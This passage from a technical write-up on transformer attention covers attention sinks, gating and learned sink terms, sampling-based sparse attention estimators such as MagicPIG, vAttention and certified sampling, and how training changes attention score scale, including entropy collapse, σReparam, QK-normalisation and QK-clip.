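Here $\mu$ is the output the head would have if the sink weren't there. To find $w$, write the log-sum of the other scores as $L = \log\sum_{j\ge2}e^{s_j}$. The softmax denominator is then $e^{s_1}+e^{L}$, so

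$$w = \frac{e^{L}}{e^{s_1}+e^{L}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-s_1)}}.$$

This is the logistic function of $L - s_1$. It is near 0 when the sink's score is well above the log-sum of the others, ½ when they are equal, and near 1 when the sink's score is well below. The sink therefore controls how much of $\mu$ the head transmits.

Suppose the sink has 80% of the weight and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 20% equally. The sum of squared weights is $0.64 + 1{,}000\times0.0002^2 = 0.64004$, so the participation number is about 1.6, which suggests that the head attends to one or two tokens. But if the sink's value vector is zero, the output is 0.2 times the average of the other 1,000 tokens' value vectors, while an approximation that keeps only the sink gives zero. If we remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the participation number is 1,000, which correctly suggests a diffuse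 approximation.

The switch also depends on the length of the text. If all the other tokens in this example score 0, the sink's score is about 8.3. The table shows what happens as the text grows if these scores don't change.

| Other tokens | Weight on the sink | Weight on the rest | Participation number, whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25 |
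| 64,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 288 |

Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, the head's output grows fourfold even if the average $\mu$ doesn't change. An estimate calibrated on short texts would have the right direction but the wrong size. In Rizwan and colleagues' small softmax model, the sink's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but it rose from about 30 times an equal share to 97 times.

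To estimate a head with a sink:

1. Find tokens that get a large weight from many different queries, and check on several texts that their keys and values hardly change.
2. Calculate the sink's score $s_1$ for the query. In models with rotary position encoding, this score also depends on the query's distance from the sink.
3. Estimate $L$ from the other scores. If they are roughly Gaussian and numerous enough, $L$ is about $\log n$ plus their mean and half their variance, where $n$ is now the number of other tokens.
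4. Renormalise the other weights so that they sum to 1, and use the resulting row to choose a sharp or diffuse approximation for $\mu$.
5. Combine the two parts using the logistic weight.

If there are several sinks, each keeps its own term, and the log-sum of their scores replaces $s_1$.

The decomposition is exact, so errors come only from the estimates of $w$ and $\mu$. Write these estimates as $\hat w$ and $\hat\mu$, and suppose the estimate of $L-s_1$ is off by at most $\eta$. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds ¼, which gives

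$$\|o-\hat o\| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\mu-v_1\| + \hat w\,\|\mu-\hat\mu\|.$$

When the switch is nearly off, a poor estimate of $\mu$ adds little absolute error to the output. But if the sink's value is also close to zero, the true output is small too, so the relative error can still be large.

The sink's term can be larger than the other tokens' combined contribution even when its value vector is short, because averaging shortens their contribution too. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, suppose their values are independent, with mean zero and typical length 1. Their average has a length of about 0.03, and multiplying by their total weight of 0.2 leaves about 0.006. A sink with weight 0.8 and a value of length 0.05 contributes 0.04, about six times as much. Leaving out the sink's term also gains little, because its value is nearly constant.

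The logistic weight has to be calculated separately for each query. If $L-s_1$ is −6 for half the queries and 2 for the rest, the average weight on the other tokens is 0.44, but putting the average of −2 into the formula gives 0.12. A head that responds only to apostrophes is an extreme case, because its average weight is a very poor guide to what it does at an apostrophe.

### Gates and learned sink terms

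Designers can also give a head another way to switch itself off. Qiu and colleagues multiply each entry of a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid function computes from the query token's vector. In models with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and the average weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The Qwen3-Next models use the same mechanism.

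Rizwan and colleagues reproduce Qiu and colleagues' comparison of several kinds of gate.

| Gate | Weight on the first token | Mean largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, on its output | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |

A gate on the values depends on the token the head attends to, so it can't switch the head off for one query and on for another. The gate still removes most of the massive activations, but it leaves a large sink.

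Gating makes the switch easier to estimate because a gate depends only on the query token's vector, whereas the switch in a head with a sink depends on the scores of all the visible tokens, and therefore on the length of the text. But a single gate value per head may be too crude. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured how much of the variance in a gated Qwen model's attention output remains after gating, with all features put on the same scale. Directions closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their variance, compared with 94.5% for weakly aligned ones. When one average gate value replaced the separate values for each feature, these figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the selective effect disappeared.

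A gate may also remove one kind of sink and add another. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 to 0 per image, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The first step of the procedure is therefore still necessary in gated models.

In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues reported that sink weight, massive activations and how evenly a model reads its context can change independently. Their evidence is strongest for the first two. In their small models, a gate cut the largest activations from 75 to 36, but the sink's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. In another model, replacing the usual sum over layers with a learned weighting cut the largest activations from 98 to 39, while the sink's share stayed about the same.

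These experiments are a poor test of gating itself because the gates stayed mostly open. Their mean value was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The evidence on how evenly the model reads its context is also inconsistent. The paper describes the gated model as much better at finding items near the end of a 768-token context, but its breakdown by quarter gives 35.7% for the first quarter and 35.9% for the last.

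A learned sink term lets a head switch off within the softmax. Gu and colleagues added a trainable key to each head and fixed its value vector at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% had a sink on the added key. Prediction loss barely changed, and the massive activations disappeared. When the added key had a fixed value vector of length 20 instead, fewer than 2% of heads used it as a sink, and some returned to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use sinks to place attention weight without changing their output.

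With a zero-valued sink term, the head's output is $w\mu$, and $s_1$ is the score of the added key. The same formula applies to the learned constant that Gollapudi and colleagues added to the softmax denominator, except that $s_1$ is the same for every query. In both cases the term has to stay in the denominator of any estimate, because leaving it out would set $w$ to 1 and make the estimated output the full $\mu$ for every query.

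## Estimating heads that are neither sharp nor diffuse

When one token's attention score is 10 points above that of each of the 99,999 others, it gets 18% of the attention weight. That is too little to approximate the head's output with that token alone, and too much to treat the output as an average over many tokens. But each method suits part of the row, so we can compute the top token's contribution exactly and estimate the rest from a random sample of the other tokens.

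### Heavy tokens plus a sample of the tail

Let $H$ be the heavy tokens, which we compute exactly, and call the other $n_T$ tokens the tail. We pick $m$ tail tokens at random, all with the same probability, and call this sample $S$. At $\beta = 1$ the estimate is

$$\hat o = \frac{\sum_{j\in H} e^{s_j}v_j + \frac{n_T}{m}\sum_{j\in S} e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{j\in H} e^{s_j} + \frac{n_T}{m}\sum_{j\in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

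The factor $n_T/m$ makes each sampled token represent that many tail tokens. The general rule in *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) is to divide each selected token's terms by its selection probability, which is 1 for a heavy token and $m/n_T$ for a tail token.

*SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the error from keeping only the top tokens into two parts. The dropped tokens' contributions are missing, and renormalising gives the kept tokens extra weight. Sampling the dropped tokens corrects both errors, because it adds an estimate of the missing terms to the numerator and the denominator.

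To find the remaining error, write $\hat N$ and $\hat D$ for the numerator and denominator of the estimate. The true numerator is exactly $o$ times the true denominator, so $\hat N - o\hat D$ would be zero without sampling error, and the heavy tokens add nothing to it. Dividing by $\hat D$ gives

$$\hat o - o = \frac{1}{\hat D}\left[\frac{n_T}{m}\sum_{j\in S} e^{s_j}(v_j-o) - \sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}(v_j-o)\right],$$

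where $T$ is the tail. Suppose the tail's values have standard deviation $\sigma$, don't depend on the scores, and have an average not far from the output. If $\delta$ is the tail's share of the attention weight, then

$$\text{standard error} \;\approx\; \delta\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{r}{m}},$$

where $r$ is the number of tail tokens divided by the tail's own participation number. If the tail tokens have equal weights, $r$ is 1.

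In the row of 100,000 tokens, $\delta$ is 0.82 and $r$ is 1, so a sample of 1,000 tail tokens gives a standard error of $0.026\sigma$. Keeping only the top token discards 82% of the weight, so the error is 0.82 times the difference between that token's value and the tail's average. If that difference is $\sigma$, the error is $0.82\sigma$, about 30 times the standard error from sampling. The standard error from sampling depends little on the length of the text. With a million tokens and the same scores, a sample of 1,000 gives $0.031\sigma$.

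Uneven tails need more care. For 100,000 Gaussian scores with standard deviation 2, $r$ is about 55 for the whole row, but setting aside the top 1,000 tokens reduces it to about 6. The table compares ways of using 2,000 tokens from this row.

| Tokens used | Error |
|---|---|
| Top 2,000 | 0.52 times the difference between the discarded and kept averages |
| 2,000 at random | standard error about $0.17\sigma$ |
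| Top 1,000 and 1,000 of the rest at random | standard error about $0.05\sigma$ |
| 2,000 draws in proportion to attention weight | standard error about $0.02\sigma$ |

The last method is the most accurate, but it requires knowing all the weights beforehand.

The split estimate can fail badly if we overlook a heavy token. Suppose we take 1,000 random tokens from the row with a lead of 10, without first setting the top token aside. In 99 samples out of 100, the top token is absent, so the estimate omits 18% of the weight. All the sampled scores are then equal, so we can't detect the mistake from the sample. In the remaining sample, the top token is counted as 100 tokens and gets 96% of the weight.

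### Sampling by attention weight

Researchers have tested these estimators on real heads while trying to make language models generate text faster. Reading the stored keys and values of a long text takes much of the time, so they try to read only a few. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024) argued in *MagicPIG* that the usual method, keeping only the tokens with the largest weights, is biased when the weights are balanced. With 16,000 tokens of text, they found layers where the top 20% of tokens held only 70% to 80% of the weight. Discarding the rest caused an error of 15% to 20% in the output.

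They illustrate the bias with a zoo that has 10 elephants, 10 pigs, 10 tigers and 70 other animals, each the only one of its species. An elephant eats 50 pounds of food a day, a pig 20, a tiger 10 and each of the others 1, so the average is 8.7 pounds per animal. Averaging over only the ten most numerous species gives 22 pounds, because it leaves out 63 animals that eat little. Averaging over 10 animals picked at random gives an estimate with a mean of 8.7 pounds and a standard deviation of 4.7.

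The corresponding method for attention draws tokens with probability equal to their attention weight and averages their values. A token drawn repeatedly needs to be read only once, so sharp rows require few reads. If the top token has 99% of the weight, 1,000 draws reach at most 11 different tokens on average. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems hidden in texts of 4,000 tokens. On problems with two operations, full attention scored 87.4, attention to only the top 6% of tokens scored 78.6, and sampling scored 88.1 while reading about 2% of the tokens. On problems with four operations, the scores were 71.4, 62.9 and 72.4, respectively.

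To avoid computing all the weights first, MagicPIG uses importance sampling. It draws tokens with known probabilities that differ from the attention weights, then divides by those probabilities to correct for the difference. The probabilities come from random planes through the space of keys and queries. Each vector gets a code that records which side of about ten planes it lies on, and MagicPIG repeats this with about 150 sets of planes. It selects a key if its code matches the query's in at least two sets. Keys that point closer to the query's direction match more often, and the angle between the two vectors gives the exact probability of selection.

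Keys and queries in trained models tend to point in nearly opposite directions, so their codes almost never match. MagicPIG therefore subtracts the average key from every key, which shifts all scores in a row by the same amount and leaves the softmax unchanged. Without this step, a query selected fewer than 0.1% of the keys, and accuracy at finding planted text dropped almost to zero.

With MagicPIG using about 4% of the computation of full attention, Llama-3.1-8B's score on RULER fell from 94.2 to 93.4 with 16,000 tokens and from 83.0 to 81.5 with 96,000. At 256,000 tokens and about 5% of the computation, one model fell from 82.5 to 80.8 and another from 78.4 to 73.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.6 to 72.7 at 3% of the computation, although Chen and colleagues describe the loss as less than 2% across tasks.

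These scores also depend on how much of the prompt gets full attention. In *vAttention*, Desai, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reran MagicPIG with their own implementation. On the hardest retrieval task, it scored 90 when both the text and the question got full attention, because the model can then find the answer before any sampling begins. It scored 60 when only the text got full attention, and 12 when they also approximated the two layers that MagicPIG normally leaves exact.

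### Choosing the sample size

Desai and colleagues compared top tokens with uniform random samples on a text of 25,000 tokens. The better choice varied between heads, and between queries in the same head. Splitting the token budget equally between the two was better than using either alone in all three cases they show. Their method, vAttention, therefore always keeps the first 128 tokens, the most recent 128 and the predicted top tokens, and samples uniformly from the rest.

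It chooses the sample size separately for each head and query. A small preliminary sample gives estimates of the softmax denominator $D$ and of $\sigma_T$, the standard deviation of the tail's exponentials. For a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, vAttention then needs

$$m \;\ge\; \left(\frac{z\,n_T\,\sigma_T}{\varepsilon D}\right)^2$$

sampled tokens, where $z$ depends on the acceptable probability of failure and is 1.96 for 5%. In the row of Gaussian scores, with the top 1,000 tokens set aside, an error of 10% takes about 830 sampled tokens and an error of 5% about 3,300. A similar rule covers the numerator. If the numerator's relative error is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and the denominator's is at most $\varepsilon_2$, which must be below ½, then the output's is at most $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$.

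The table shows average scores on seven of RULER's harder tasks with 32,000 tokens of text, when each method used 10% of the tokens. HashAttention is a faster but less accurate way of finding the top tokens.

| Model | Full attention | True top tokens | True top tokens and sample | HashAttention | HashAttention and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 86.6 |
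| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.4 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 56.9 |

The sample helps most when the search for top tokens is poor. In a wider comparison using only 2% of the tokens, it also made a large difference in some models even with the true top tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.1 with top tokens alone and 87.2 with a sample added. But letting each head keep enough top tokens to reach a fixed share of the weight already gave 86.1, so most of that gain may come from adapting the number of tokens to the head. Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence for sampling, because it scored 41.6 with top tokens alone, 59.3 with a sample and 51.2 with a fixed share of the weight. Qwen3-30B scored about 91 with or without a sample.

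Sampling has another advantage in models with many layers, because its random errors partly cancel. Desai and colleagues compare the accumulated error to a random walk. If each of 32 layers adds the same bias, the total is 32 times the bias of one layer, but independent random errors of that size add up to only about 5.7 times the error of one layer.

The guarantee is only approximate because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation, but it required 2.8 times as many samples in a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens. The preliminary sample can also miss a heavy token and underestimate the spread, as in the example above. Li (2026) reports in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* that vAttention's released code chooses the sample size for the denominator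 alone, which doesn't bound the error of the output.

### A certificate for every query

Li's method samples tail tokens in proportion to their attention weights and checks the error of each output without the normal approximation. Let $u_j = e^{s_j - s_{\max}}$, so the top token has $u_j = 1$. The method works as follows:

1. Add to each score an independent random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
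2. Keep every token for which the sum is at least $s_{\max} + \log\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Tokens with $u_j \ge \tau$ always pass, and the others pass with probability $u_j/\tau$.
3. Use the exact exponentials of the tokens that always pass. Count each of the others as $\tau$, which is $u_j$ divided by its probability of passing.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the output's error. If it exceeds the target, lower $\tau$ slightly, which only adds tokens, and repeat.
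5. If no threshold is good enough, compute full attention.

In the row with a lead of 10, a threshold of 0.0045 keeps the top token and about 1% of the others, much like the sample of 1,000 above. With a chosen probability, usually 95%, the bounds hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so stopping at the first success doesn't invalidate them.

At the best threshold, the estimate requires about $2\log(4/p)/\varepsilon^2$ values, where $p$ is the probability of failure. For $p = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 880, whatever the length of the text. Li also proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even with access to every key and weight. The proof uses a text in which all keys are identical, so the weights give no information about the values, and estimating the output amounts to estimating an average from a random sample.

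Here the error target $\varepsilon$ is relative to the attention-weighted typical length of the values, not the length of the output. The output is shorter because values partly cancel when a head averages them. In Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens, the median output was 3.6 times shorter than the values, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows an error of 36% of the output's length. Certifying the error relative to the output's length requires 2.3 to 4.6 times as many tokens.

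Li tested three models on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table compares the certified method, with a target of 0.1, to keeping a similar number of true top tokens. Errors are on the scale of the values.

| Model and text | Tokens read | Certified, 90th percentile | Certified, largest | Top tokens, 90th percentile | Top tokens, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 16,000 | 2.70% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.43 |
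| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER, 32,000 | 1.35% | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER, 128,000 | 0.46% | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, RULER, 32,000 | 1.50% | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.109 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER, 32,000 | 1.73% | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.103 | 0.67 |

No certificate failed in any of 120 configurations. Typical errors were about a tenth of the target, so the method reads more tokens than it needs to. A stopping rule based on the normal approximation read about a third to a half as many. It missed its target for the denominator on fewer than 2% of queries overall, but on 12 of 40 in one head.

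The tail matters most in tasks that use the whole text. When the models had to find the most common words in 32,000 tokens, full attention scored 27.8 in Llama, 86.0 in Qwen3 and 74.8 in Qwen2.5. Using only the true top tokens lowered the scores to 12.0, 44.4 and 34.4, while the certified method scored 25.2, 86.0 and 74.4. This fits the earlier RULER results, where counting words needed far more top tokens than finding a planted sentence.

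It is less clear that the certificate itself improves a model's answers. To find its sample, the method scans a compressed copy of every key, so it reads 19% to 37% as much data as full attention. When the best uncertified methods, including MagicPIG, read that much data, they had similar typical errors and scored as well on the tasks, but their largest errors were at least 4.9 times as large as the certified method's.

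The scan may be hard to avoid. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that no fast algorithm can find a small set of tokens with substantial weight for every input. This holds even if the attention is highly concentrated and the algorithm can process the keys in advance.

### One input at a time

The probability in these guarantees is over the random sampling of tokens from a fixed text. Each certificate covers one head at one generated token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so generating 512 tokens takes about 524,000 attention calculations. If each has a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee allows about 26,000 failures on average. Li covers the whole generation by reducing the chance of failure to about one in ten million per calculation, which requires only 1.5 to 1.7 times as many sampled tokens. Even then, the guarantee doesn't extend to the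 model's final outputs.

All these methods also require the actual queries, keys and values, so they reduce the computation needed to run the model on a text but don't predict how it would behave on another. To find a head's average output over many texts with these methods, we would still have to run the model on a sample of them, which mechanistic estimation is meant to avoid.

Splitting tokens into heavy tokens and a tail can still be useful for these heads. If a head's heavy tokens are predictable, such as a sink and the previous token, an average over a distribution of texts could replace sampling the tail. But the error would then include differences between texts, which a sample from one text can't measure. In the row with a lead of 10, 1,000 sampled tokens determine the tail's average to within about $0.03\sigma$. But if the tail's average in another text differs by $\sigma$, the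 head's output changes by $0.82\sigma$.

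## Checking whether training keeps a head in its regime

An approximation that suits a head at the start of training can fail later, because training changes the size of the scores. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so lengthening both by the same factor multiplies the score by the square of that factor. In the row where one token's score leads 99,999 others by 10, lengthening the queries and keys by 22% each raises the lead to 15 and the top token's weight from 18% to 97%. In a diffuse row, lengthening them by 73% each triples the standard deviation of the scores. For 10,000 Gaussian scores, an increase in standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the softmax denominator's typical error from 1.3% to 90%.

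The growth can also reinforce itself. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, point out that a change in a key moves the score in proportion to the length of the query, and a change in a query moves it in proportion to the length of the key. Each training step therefore moves the scores more as both get longer. *MERIT* (2025) describes the result in GPT models trained on large batches, which need a higher learning rate (larger steps). The largest score rises sharply, and heads end up giving all their weight to one token.

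### Entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues tracked average attention entropy during training and found that low entropy and unstable loss appeared together in image, translation and speech models. In a well-tuned vision transformer, early oscillations in the loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero, which they called entropy collapse, and training diverged.

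Their lower bound on entropy shows how far it can fall for weights of a given size. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most it can lengthen any vector. Let $S$ be the spectral norm of the product of the query and key matrices, times the spectral norm of $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. No row of scores can be longer than $S$, and for $n$ tokens

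$$H \;\ge\; \log\big(1+(n-1)b\big) + \frac{S\sqrt{n(n-1)}\;b}{1+(n-1)b}, \qquad b = e^{-S\sqrt{n/(n-1)}}.$$

With 1,000 tokens, the minimum entropy is 6.4 nats at $S = 5$, 0.48 at $S = 10$ and 0.005 at $S = 15$. Entropy can therefore collapse after the weights grow modestly.

The bound guarantees almost nothing about a real layer. If layer normalisation gives the entries of each token vector a mean square of 1, the spectral norm of $XX^\top$ is at least $n$. With 1,000 tokens, a query-key product with a spectral norm of only 0.02 then gives $S \ge 20$, so the lower bound on entropy is at most 0.00004 nats, whatever the head's actual entropy is.

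Zhai and colleagues trace the growth partly to the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each entry of the gradient, so the spectral norm of its update to a $w \times w$ matrix grows roughly like $\sqrt w$. Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of $\widehat W$ is then simply the size of $\gamma$, whose steps don't get larger with the width of the matrix. Because $\gamma$ can still grow, this slows the growth of the scores without capping them. Leaving out $\gamma$ would impose a cap, but it reduced accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark from 82.2% to 69.8%.

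On ImageNet, the ordinary model diverged under seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (a period of gradually rising learning rate). With σReparam, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. Zhai and colleagues also removed layer normalisation from the σReparam model, so this comparison doesn't isolate σReparam's effect. Their translation experiments isolate it better because they added σReparam to otherwise identical models. DeepNorm, in the table, is an existing method that rescales skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

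| Translation model | Layers in encoder and in decoder | Diverged without σReparam | Diverged with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Standard | 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Standard | 100 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepNorm | 100 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

σReparam made training more stable but lowered the BLEU score. The only 100-layer DeepNorm model that trained successfully without it scored 29.2 on the test set, while the models with it averaged 28.0.

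### Starting in each regime

Giorlandino and Goldt tested models that started on either side of their random-energy threshold. They set the initial standard deviation of the scores to $c\sqrt{\log n}$, which puts the threshold at $c=\sqrt2$ when the tokens are dissimilar. They then trained the models to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

In a model with one layer and one head, a small $c$ let attention diversify during training, and the model learned. With a large $c$, entropy quickly went to near zero and the test loss showed that the model had failed to train effectively. The deeper models gave these results:

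| Initial scale $c$ | Layers | Strength of attention skip connections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.02 | 60 | 1.5 and 2 | Trained |
| about 0.02 | 60 | 1 | Failed, with rank collapse |
| 1.8 | 12 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | Failed, with entropy collapse |

The main text describes all of these as 60-layer models, but the appendix gives 12 layers for the sharp ones. Giorlandino and Goldt chose the smaller depth so that rank collapse couldn't explain the failure. But the comparison has no 12-layer model with a small $c$, so the one-layer experiment is better evidence that the initial scale matters.

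The smaller scale comes from the default settings of a widely used software library. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an untrained head at this scale has almost exactly uniform attention and the diffuse approximation is very accurate.

The gradient explains why a sharp start is hard to leave. If $L$ is the loss, its derivative with respect to the score of token $j$ is

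$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j-o)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial o}.$$

When the top token has nearly all the weight, $a_j$ is tiny for every other token and $v_j - o$ is tiny for the top token, so the derivatives are small and the head barely learns to shift weight to other tokens. A diffuse row over 10,000 tokens also has small derivatives, because every $a_j$ is about 0.0001. Giorlandino and Goldt prove that the query and key gradients vanish in their diffuse phase as the text gets longer. Diffuse models can still learn because the token vectors receive gradients through the skip connections from the first training step.

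Those first updates also break the symmetry between tokens that the theory assumes. The formulas describe an untrained model, and they don't guarantee that a head will stay diffuse. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar break in the geometry of token vectors. Most of their 156 untrained networks drifted towards one of two extremes, depending on initial scale, while eight trained models from five families all settled between them.

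### Does low entropy cause the instability?

Zhai and colleagues tested whether low attention entropy makes training unstable by multiplying all the attention scores in a vision transformer by 10. When they did this at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy dropped less and the model recovered, but with lower accuracy than an undisturbed model. However, multiplying the scores also magnifies the effect of every later change to the queries and keys, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. They concluded that the causal relationship was unclear.

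Low attention entropy evidently doesn't always mean that training will fail. In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) saw near-zero entropy in models that trained normally. They call the collapse "benign" when each token attends almost only to itself, and "malignant" when the attention matrix is sparse and also low-rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The model usually crashes in the malignant case. In one crash, the spectral norm of the query-key product rose gradually and then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. The paper attributes the crash to the concentration of that product in a few directions. Zhai and colleagues had described collapsed attention matrices as high-rank, so the two groups disagree about what a harmful collapse looks like.

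In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-class models with deliberate rounding errors. Even when the errors were outside the query-key path, in the gradients of the feed-forward blocks or the values, the query weights grew uncontrollably and all four runs collapsed. Normalising the queries and keys prevented collapse in four matching runs, although the errors continued.

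In another test, they removed from every update the part lying along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices. The query matrix's spectral norm stayed between 11 and 15, and none of the four runs collapsed. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm reached 237 to 491 and two of the four runs collapsed. This is good evidence that uncontrolled growth in the query and key weights causes the collapse, at least when rounding errors trigger it. Anson and Aitchison's result also supports this, and their experiment didn't deliberately introduce a fault. A model with about a billion parameters was unstable at one learning rate, but it trained stably when they lowered the rate for the query and key weights alone.

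Attention that sharpens too early can also harm a model without crashing its training. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, cut the learning rate of the query and key weights to a quarter in the upper half of a 270-million-parameter model, for roughly the first 3% to 12% of training. Upper-layer attention became sharp at 20% of training instead of 3%, and final perplexity improved from 26.8 to 26.3. Halving the learning rate everywhere worsened perplexity to 31.4, so slower training alone doesn't explain the gain. Zhu and colleagues argue that the upper layers had been committing to features that the lower layers were still changing. In a LLaMA-style model, which uses a gated feed-forward block, the same intervention improved perplexity by only 0.02.

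Low entropy is therefore better seen as a result of large scores than as the root cause of instability, though it can slow further learning. In a benign collapse, the head always attends to its own token, which makes its output very easy to approximate.

### Normalising and clipping

Query-key normalisation divides each query and key by the root mean square of its entries before taking the dot product. Both vectors then have length $\sqrt{d_k}$, so after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ every score lies between $-\sqrt{d_k}$ and $\sqrt{d_k}$. These limits are ±8 for keys with 64 entries and ±11.3 for keys with 128. Most versions also multiply each normalised entry by its own learned gain, although *IMU-1* (2026) uses a single gain for the scores. The limits scale with the gains, so they change if training changes the gains.

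Google's Gemma 3 normalises queries and keys, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports moderate maximum scores with no runaway growth in a 160-million-parameter model that copies its method. Other recent reports describe failures:

- *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), on a transformer for tabular data, found that the learned gains kept growing after normalisation. Its developers removed them, along with a separate learned scale on the queries, and applied weight decay to the remaining coefficient.
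- *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) used the layer-wise normalisation of OLMo-3, which constrains all the heads in a layer together. With the Muon optimiser, a few heads still developed very large scores. Normalising each head separately suppressed the growth.

QK-clip, which Moonshot introduced with its Kimi K2 model, rescales a head's weights after its scores grow too large. The training program records each head's largest score $s_{\max}$ and, if it exceeds a threshold $t$, multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{t/s_{\max}}$ each. A largest score of 400 with a threshold of 100 would halve both matrices. Scores can still exceed $t$ before the next correction. Soft-capping, which Gemma 2 used, instead replaces each score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, so no score can exceed $c$. It also shrinks the gaps between large scores. With $c = 50$, scores of 60 and 50 become 41.7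 and 38.1, and a sharp approximation has to use the smaller gap.

Anson and Aitchison compared the methods in models with about a billion parameters, trained for 5,000 steps. All performed similarly at a low learning rate. At the highest rate, QK-clip became unstable but normalisation did not. Normalisation is awkward for latent attention, which saves memory by storing compressed keys, but *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) applies it without storing the full keys. In that paper's tests, the largest score under normalisation grew slowly and levelled off below the range where QK-clip held it.

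Normalisation also changes what a head can compute. *QUEST* (2026) explains that a query's length sets how sharp its attention row is, while a key's length sets how strongly that token attracts attention. Normalisation discards both lengths. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) treats this as a loss of information and tries to restore it while keeping the scores bounded. The loss makes estimation easier, because length no longer gives queries in the same head different temperatures.

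### What to track over checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. For each head, these measurements show whether an approximation still applies:

| Measurement | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Weight outside the kept tokens | Error of a sharp approximation |
| Participation number, with any sink removed | Whether an average over many tokens is stable |
| Range and standard deviation of the scores | Whether the covariance expansion and the Gaussian estimates still apply |
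| Spectral norm of the query-key product, and the share of its squared singular values in the top few | Early signs of runaway growth |
| Learned gains | Whether a cap on the scores is moving |

The texts and query positions should be the same at every checkpoint, since entropy and the participation number depend on context length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* goes further and computes entropy over a fixed set of visible positions.

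The training loss cannot replace these measurements. In the NVIDIA model, the gains grew while the loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradient rose only later. Rising entropy can also be a warning. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) measured entropy at 0.65 to 0.69 of its maximum in healthy small models, and at 0.94 to 0.99 in models whose token vectors had become nearly alike. Because the gains can grow gradually and then suddenly, a good result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about a much later one.

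A cap on the scores limits how sharp a row can be. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $R$, the participation number is at least $n/\cosh^2(R/2)$. The table gives this bound for $n = 100{,}000$ tokens, along with the earlier bound on the error from stopping at the covariance term. $W$ is the largest distance between two values.

| Range $R$ | Largest possible top weight | Smallest possible participation number | Bound on covariance error |
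|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | about 78,600 | $0.125W$ |
| 4 | 0.0005 | about 7,100 | $2W$ |
| 8 | 0.03 | 134 | $8W$ |
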